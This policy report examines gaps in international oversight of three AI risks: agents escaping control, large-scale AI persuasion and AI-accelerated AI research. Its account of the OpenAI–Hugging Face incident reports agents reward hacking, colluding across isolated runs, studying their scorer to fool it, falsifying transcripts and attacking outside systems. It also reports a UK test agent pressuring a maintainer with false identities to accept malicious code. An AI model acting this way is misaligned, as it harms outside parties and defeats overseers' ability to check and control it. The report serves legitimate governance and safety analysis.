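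### What OpenAI, METR and the UN Panel concluded

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of circumstances. Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible, the research model's training had made it very persistent, and agents came across messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned work. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, which supports the view that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI also found that training contributed to the incident because some agents had earned rewards by cheating. The rewards reinforced the habit, and cheating became more common as training went on.

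The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

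METR and OpenAI disagree about why the models broke in. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that they did so to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive. The difference matters for safety because a developer can close the leak that lets an agent steal answers, but an agent that studies its scorer is targeting the means by which people check it.

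METR disclosed limits on its access. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR says that the text notes every important removal. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start but says that nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's response was out of scope, so METR did not examine why the alert of 27 June failed to stop the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had said in advance that the review would answer specific questions and would not be a full investigation of causes.

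The third account is the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September. It relies on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a possible route to loss of control. The Panel found that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

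The finding most relevant to mandates is that AI failures can cross company and national borders, while no single organization or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. The Panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations. Press reports that present the brief as a UN demand for new rules therefore overstate it.

### The British tests and the Medicare portal

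The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in its own tests in July 2026. As Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts, the institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions directed at real online projects or people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

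The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) does not carry over to commercial products, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The tests do show that the problem extends beyond one company's test environment and that a government can cause such an incident. If the maintainer had lived abroad and accepted the code, the British state would have been responsible for the test that harmed a foreign project.

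In the other case, which did cross a border, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health statistics database on 18 June 2026 through a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The prime minister disclosed it on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

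A delay of that length can occur because the developer did not notice what its agent had done, which calls for a duty to monitor agents, or because it noticed and said nothing, which calls for a duty to report. In the Hugging Face case, most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed, since it told Hugging Face on the same day that it found the connection. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware would therefore have changed little in that case.

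### Were these ordinary security failures?

Many security specialists blame the Hugging Face incident more on OpenAI's precautions than on AI. In their view, the company ran hacking software in a poorly isolated environment, and the software got out. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it a containment failure with the safeties turned off, and Jake Williams called it a massive control failure. Legal IT Insider describes such verdicts as close to unanimous.

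Considerable evidence supports this view. OpenAI had deliberately removed its usual safeguards for the test. It reports that adding the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside the bounds of the test. A more cautious team might have ended the test after the alerts of June and July, before the attack. Even the Panel's press release gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson".

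The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers this explanation correct but incomplete. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. According to the Panel's brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, a system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, whereas one with a bad goal gets better at pursuing it. Safeguards that work today might therefore fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

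METR's evidence favours the Panel on this point. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, so they were not simply confused about the rules. However, METR warns that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that are often unreliable. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

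It was not the only incident. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI disclosed six more of its own in September. Most of these were far less serious.

The two readings can be reconciled. The sceptics explain how the environment let the agents get out, while the Panel asks what in the agents' goal led them to try. Better security would probably have prevented this incident and is the quickest remedy available, but it would not change what the agents were trying to do. Developers will also have to keep testing models without safeguards to find out what the models can do.

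Even if the sceptical reading is correct, the mandate gap remains, because no sector agency inspects a badly sealed test at a company that trains frontier models.

### Notification, logs and shutdown across borders

The five-question test gives similar answers for both risks.

| Question | Autonomous replication | Loss of control over an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | In part: the ITU deals with the networks that copies would use, and the Security Council with threats to peace | In part: the UN Panel studies it, and the Security Council could treat a grave case as a threat to peace |
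| Power | The Security Council could order states to act, and the ITU could not | The same for the Security Council, while the Panel can only publish |
| Access | None: cloud providers hold the relevant records | None: the developer holds the logs |
| Trigger | None | None |
| Reach | Good for the Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members | The same |

No international body had a right to be notified in any of the three cases. The founding texts of the eight bodies examined earlier do not require anyone to report an AI system that leaves its test environment. No state had to report the Medicare case to the WHO, even though the database held health statistics, because an agent reading a statistics portal is not the kind of health emergency that states must report.

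In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. In October 2026, three US agencies defined "control incidents" as significant actions that highly capable agents take without being directed to, and that break the limits set by their task or by human oversight. According to Eurasia Review, these practices are voluntary and there is no common international record of such incidents.

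For now, developers decide what others learn. In September, OpenAI announced a framework under which any employee can flag misaligned behaviour and ask the company to publish a report on it. The company's technical staff decide whether to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. This improves on irregular disclosure, but a foreign government cannot rely on it.

The company also decided who could see its logs. METR saw more than a thousand transcripts because OpenAI invited it, and the UN Panel had to rely on what METR and the companies had published. A LessWrong forum commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* proposed making such investigations compulsory for incidents above a set level of severity, with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR asks companies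 to record incidents systematically and to let independent researchers examine the most serious ones.

Besides a legal right to the transcripts, an investigator would need records that the agents could not have accessed. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, so that a recorded command was not the one that had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. An outside body would need independent records to check that claim.

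Cloud providers, rather than developers, hold the records useful for detecting replication. Bollinger and colleagues list twelve kinds of trace that an uncontrolled system might leave. They rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected replication across infrastructure as low for outsiders and high for someone with regulatory access. They propose an international monitoring network, independent of developers, that would start with public data and charitable funding. The network could begin without a treaty, but by the paper's own rating, public data alone won't reveal most cases of replication.

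Criminal law comes closest to providing a cross-border power over logs. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, one member state can ask another to preserve computer data quickly and hand it over for an investigation. But the convention's offences require a person who acted intentionally, and it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI intended the access to Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. China is also not a party to the convention.

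Shutdown was fairly simple in July because the models ran on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI ended its tests, and Hugging Face removed the intruders from its systems. National authorities also have some power over developers. According to Lawfare, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Such an order works on a company within the government's jurisdiction but doesn't stop a copy running on a rented server in another country.

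Stopping a copy of an AI agent would take an order from the country where its server is located. The Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) recognizes that members may cut off private communications that appear dangerous to their security, and may suspend international services if they notify the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General. Each state decides for itself, and the ITU passes on the notice. If copies were running in nine countries, nine governments would have to identify the right machines and act at about the same time, because any surviving copy could replicate again.

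The Security Council could order all of them to do so, subject to the veto, but nobody would have a duty to tell the Council that the copies existed.

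## Large-scale persuasion

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an AI system that persuades people does not need to break into other people's machines, because people talk to chatbots willingly. It can do harm on a national scale while staying on its developer's servers and under its developer's control.

### Messages, conversations and manipulation

Persuasive messages, meaning fixed texts such as leaflets or social media posts, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. AI makes them cheaper to write, but voters already get more political advertising than they read, and readers can't get answers to their objections from a fixed text.

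A persuasive AI system holds conversations, possibly with millions of people at once, and adapts its replies. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), it has advantages over a human persuader because it can draft many replies and pick the one most likely to work, never gets tired, and has no reputation to protect. Human canvassers can also refuse to deliver a message, or can tell a journalist about it, which limits what a campaign can ask of them.

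Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices.

Whoever controls a widely used, persuasive AI assistant could tilt elections or public support for a war, and gain power that voters cannot easily take back. Strong manipulation of a single officer with authority over weapons might also be catastrophic. An AI system with misaligned objectives might use persuasion on the people who audit it, which could lead to loss of control. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) mention this danger in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. These routes to catastrophe remain hypothetical, and experiments so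 far mostly measure ordinary persuasion in conversation.

### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved an average of about 9 points toward the model's position. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which supports treating messages and conversational systems as separate risks.

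The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to argue with information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than one point. Extra training had a larger effect. Having a second model choose the most promising reply each time raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. In the most persuasive set-ups, however, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

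The 2026 study compared AI with skilled humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that let them study the AI that had beaten them, the AI still won by 4.1 points.

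The AI lost its lead over debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a debater's speed and length, roughly 50 words every minute and a half. Normally it wrote almost 300 words in under a second. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

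AI also changed what people did. In the same study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no correlation between a system's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour, so testing how well a model changes opinions may be a poor guide to how well it can get people to act.

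These effects fade considerably. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months. These studies tested one or a few conversations with paid volunteers. Nobody yet knows whether daily conversations with the same assistant would sustain or increase the effect.

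### How reach changes the result

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a system talks with 10 million people and shifts opinion by 3 points. If this means that 3 in every 100 people change their view, and 40% of those changes last, the result is 10,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 120,000 lasting changes of view. In practice, a shift in an average score doesn't translate so neatly into a number of people who change their view.

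The most important number is how many people would choose to talk with a chatbot at all. Persuasion experiments do not measure this, because researchers recruit and pay the participants. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 wrote two or more statements to the chatbot.

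| Illustrative case | People who converse | Change their view (3%) | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million converse, 40% of changes last | 10,000,000 | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| All 10 million converse, 14% of changes last | 10,000,000 | 300,000 | 42,000 |
| 10 million see an advertisement like Chen's, 40% of changes last | about 88,000 | about 2,700 | about 1,100 |

Faster fading cuts the result to about a third, while realistic recruitment cuts it by a factor of more than 100.

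Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that advertising keeps only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. Using the median expert's estimate of 14% would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, though they tested models that are now well behind the frontier.

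A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to recruit an audience. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and some of them discuss politics. If an assistant with 300 million users shifted their opinion by a tenth of a point, it would change as many minds at first as the 3-point shift among 10 million people. Such a small shift would also be very hard to detect, since even the large 2026 experiments had a margin of error of about 1.5 points on their main comparisons. A developer that quietly favours one side, or an intruder who tampers with its model, therefore seems a more plausible route to catastrophe than a campaign that has to find its own audience.

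### How developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

In the 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (a public guide to how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

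OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", and it holds that persuasion does not meet these criteria. The experiments suggest that persuasion is measurable, so the main obstacle is probably the last criterion, since campaigns take time and opinions can change back. But an election result may be harder to undo than a change of opinion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to do part of the work of resisting persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He points out that the company's old "critical" level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

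The removal was only partial, since OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also lists it as a systemic risk. OpenAI is now revising both documents involved in the 2025 change. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In October it made human agency one of the Model Spec's five core values, though it conceded that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

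Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such models, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's last criterion rests on much the same considerations, so the companies may disagree more about whether a slow danger belongs in a safety framework than about the danger itself.

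Google DeepMind has also tested for manipulation directly, in nine studies with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Its researchers told models to manipulate participants on subjects such as investments and food supplements. The models were least successful on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. King cautions that results in the laboratory do not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

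The companies set all these commitments themselves. Google aims to inform governments if a model crosses a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but Google decides whether that has happened.

### UNESCO, the ITU, human rights bodies and election authorities

The five-question test gives better answers on subject for persuasion than it did for replication, but access is just as poor.

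| Question | UNESCO | ITU | UN human rights bodies | National election authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | In part: communication and the free flow of ideas | No: networks, whatever they carry | Yes: freedom of opinion and genuine elections | In part: election campaigns |
| Power | Recommendations, and treaties that states may join | None over persuasion | Findings and recommendations to states | Often fines and orders under national law |
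| Access | None | None | None: states and complainants supply the information | Campaign accounts, but rarely a developer's records |
| Trigger | None | None | A state's periodic report, or a complaint where the state allows one | An election or a complaint |
| Reach | Weak: the United States is due to leave at the end of 2026 | Wide, but only for telecommunications | Partial: China has not ratified the main treaty | One country |

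Human rights bodies have the best claim to a mandate over large-scale persuasion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to hold opinions without interference and the right to vote in genuine elections. The Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the Covenant, said in 1996 that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". A state that let a company manipulate its voters could therefore have to answer to the Committee. But the Committee deals with governments rather than developers, and an individual complaint normally has to go through the national courts first, so the Committee would not consider it until long after the election.

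UNESCO's Constitution commits it to promoting the free flow of ideas, which is an awkward basis for restricting persuasion. ITU members have the right to cut off dangerous communications, but that would be a crude way to deal with a chatbot that millions of people also use for work.

Election authorities have real powers but focus mainly on parties and campaign spending. A developer that biased its own AI assistant toward one side in an election might spend nothing that counts as a campaign expense, and it might be based in another country. No international election authority could step in, because the UN normally helps with elections only when the state concerned asks or a UN body instructs it to.

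### The free-expression objection

Giving an international body power over persuasion could do more damage than the persuasion itself. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". A main purpose of this freedom is to let people persuade others. States may restrict it only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The body's members would include governments that imprison their critics, and these governments could call an opposition's successful arguments "manipulation" to justify suppressing them.

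The experimental results strengthen this objection. AI persuades mainly by giving people a lot of information, so a limit on persuasiveness would also restrict systems that inform people well. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. Article 19 also allows no exceptions to the right to hold opinions without interference. This supports requiring states to give people's judgement some protection from manipulation, but not letting an international body decide which arguments are acceptable.

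One reply is that the body could measure how well a model persuades people without approving or forbidding any opinion. It could run a standard experiment on issues from both sides of politics and record the average shift in participants' views. It could then require any developer whose model exceeds a threshold to report the result and guard the model against theft.

This works reasonably well for testing and reporting, but choosing the threshold is difficult. Frontier models are already more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, without any known catastrophe, so expert human level is probably too low a threshold or the wrong measure. A model's score also depends on its instructions and later training. The 2025 experiments showed that someone with modest resources can make a small open model much more persuasive after its release. Google DeepMind found that success in one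 field does not predict success in another, so testers would have to decide which subjects matter, which is partly a political choice.

The reply is weaker once a model exceeds the threshold and somebody has to restrict its use. Banning it from arguing about immigration, or requiring its claims to be true, would regulate content, but limiting the length and speed of its messages would not. The 2026 study suggests that such a limit could make a model only about as persuasive as a good human debater. However, nobody would want the limit applied to a chatbot that is helping a student with chemistry, so the regulator would have to determine which conversations count as persuasion, and it could hardly do that without examining their content.

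## AI-accelerated AI research

Outside researchers measured persuasion by paying volunteers to talk with released models. They can't run a comparable experiment on AI-accelerated AI research, because the AI agents, the human researchers and most of the results stay inside the developer.

### How the feedback loop works

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI research as a chain of steps. Researchers design a possible improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add what works to a main training run. AI can speed up many of these steps, and each gain can help to produce the next one:

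1. A developer finishes a model and gives it to its own staff as a research agent.
2. The agents write code, run experiments and find bugs, so the company in effect has a larger research workforce.
3. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, data and training methods sooner.
4. The next model is better at research, or cheaper to run, so the company can use more copies of it, and the cycle starts again.

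*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper focuses on software because improved software can feed back into research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

They also estimate how large the automated workforce could become. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. It also leaves out the computing power needed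 for their experiments.

A developer could go through the loop several times using models that it never sells, so no sector regulator would encounter them.

The loop could do a lot of good, such as bringing forward medical cures or speeding up safety research, but defences may not speed up as much as threats. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. They also warn that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to spot problems, that a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successors, and that a small lead over rival companies or states could become overwhelming.

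### What the companies measure

Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of automation, an index that rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates under close human direction, and none has reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it notes that its own models made the ratings.

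OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The term "intern" seems fair because the agents still needed supervision. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote.

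Evidence from outside the companies is thin and mixed. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also note that success on benchmarks may not translate into real productivity gains.

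The companies also distinguish automating tasks from accelerating progress. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, even though Claude now writes over 80% of its approved code.

### Why 26% of the work is not a 26% saving in time

Suppose AI reduced the time for a share *s* of the research to zero while everything else continued at its old pace. The remaining work would take 1 − *s* of the original time, so research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If *s* is 26%, that is 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead made that share go *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up would be smaller, at 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

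| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share takes no time | If it takes a quarter of the time | If it takes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

When Claude leads the work, somebody still has to write the prompt, supervise the agent and check the result, and an experiment that needs a week of computing still takes a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The index also rates tasks rather than hours, and a quarter of the tasks may take up much more or less than a quarter of the hours.

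People closely direct much of the work at AL3 and above, so it would be an even bigger mistake to put the figure for that work into the formula and conclude that Anthropic works ten times as fast. According to a guess in an earlier post on Redwood Research's blog, AI could write 90% of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write large amounts of low-value code.

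The formula can also give too low a number. It assumes that researchers do the same work as before, only faster, but agents may run useful experiments that nobody had time for.

Even when researchers work faster, opinions differ on how much this speeds up AI progress. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. These estimates of the required gain run from about 5 to 40 times, too wide a range for a regulator to turn a productivity survey into a warning threshold.

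### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort;
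- how much more research effort a company gets from a more capable model;
- how much more capable a model becomes when algorithms improve.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

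Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, compounded. A 15% gain per point would have required productivity to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point is probably below 9%. They conclude that the loop does not currently sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

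Their result depends heavily on the return to research. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. Using that estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. Research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation helps show which data are missing, but it would be unwise to rely on the gap between 9% and 15%.

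Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, ask what would happen once AI did all the research. The answer depends on a number, *r*, which measures the growth of the automated workforce against the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

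At these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes nothing else becomes a bottleneck. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

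The two papers agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold. Chan and colleagues, who cite Cunningham and colleagues on this point, add that newer systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule that out, but they give more attention to what could stop the loop.

Computing power may matter most. If experiments need proportionally more of it as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, software alone might be enough. Nobody has the data to settle this. AI may also improve only part of the process. For example, if two stages of training each use half the computing power and AI reduces one stage's use to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half, and improving that stage further barely reduces it. AI may also get very good at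 research tasks with an easily checked answer without getting much better at anything else.

Forecasts vary as well. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

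A government doesn't have to decide who is right before it acts, because both papers ask for largely the same missing information.

### Access is the decisive gap

No specialized agency focuses on automated AI research. UNESCO and the UN's scientific panel on AI could study it, but only the Security Council could bind the states that host developers, as with replication and loss of control.

A trigger is harder to identify here than for the other risks. A company may notice when agents break into its servers, but faster research may produce no single event to report. Somebody would have to decide what pace of research counts as a warning and measure that pace continuously.

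At present only the developers can do that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. Anthropic's staff records, OpenAI's agent logs and the surveys of researchers' productivity all come from the company they describe. Even if states made an existing agency responsible for the subject and gave it the power to act and a trigger for doing so, the agency would still have to ask the developer whether the trigger had occurred.

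Such evidence can be weak. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, since the model had already reached the top of most of the tests. These employees were informed and may well have been right, but an agency that received only the conclusion would not have known that so few people were surveyed.

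### What a reporting duty would have to contain

Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI for its own research or do not specify which indicators to report. They want standardized reports to governments and outside auditors. The table combines their proposals with the data that Cunningham and colleagues request. The possible distortions are inferences from how each measure works.

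| What the company would report | What it would help establish | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on researchers, on computing power for experiments and on running research agents | Whether people or computing power limit progress | Move costs from one category to another |
| Share of research contributions that AI produces | How far automation has gone | Count trivial contributions, or have a person formally approve AI work |
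| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Whether progress is accelerating | Choose favourable tests |
| Rules for using new models internally, and incidents involving them | Whether people still oversee the research | Define an incident narrowly |

Records of how researchers spend their time would also help, because the speed-up formula needs hours rather than tasks. It would also be cheap to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as a substitute for an expensive experiment that would randomly assign staff and computing power.

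Companies can reasonably object that a detailed breakdown of their experiments could reveal to competitors which methods look promising. OpenAI supports legally requiring companies to track their progress publicly, but says its own disclosures have to balance openness against security and the protection of proprietary information. This is a strong objection to publishing everything, but a much weaker one to confidential reports. Most of the useful figures are totals and growth rates, which don't reveal how an algorithm works. An auditor could check the underlying records and publish only a range. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain at an international body, because some member governments would want their own companies to catch up.

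The more serious problem is that companies could game the measure. They may want a high automation figure when they talk to investors and a low one when crossing a threshold would bring new duties. If the duties began when AI led half of the work, a company could stay below the threshold without slowing its research by dividing tasks into smaller pieces and having an employee approve each one.

Using several measures would make it harder for a company to understate its automation. If it reported little automation, it would have to explain why its spending on research agents had multiplied and its algorithms were improving faster. An auditor would also need the original records. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce its index with outside validation. That would at least allow comparisons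 between companies, as long as the validators made the ratings rather than each company's own model.

### Requests to pace the frontier

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", roughly 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical means and rules for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research. These employees include senior staff at the major Western developers.

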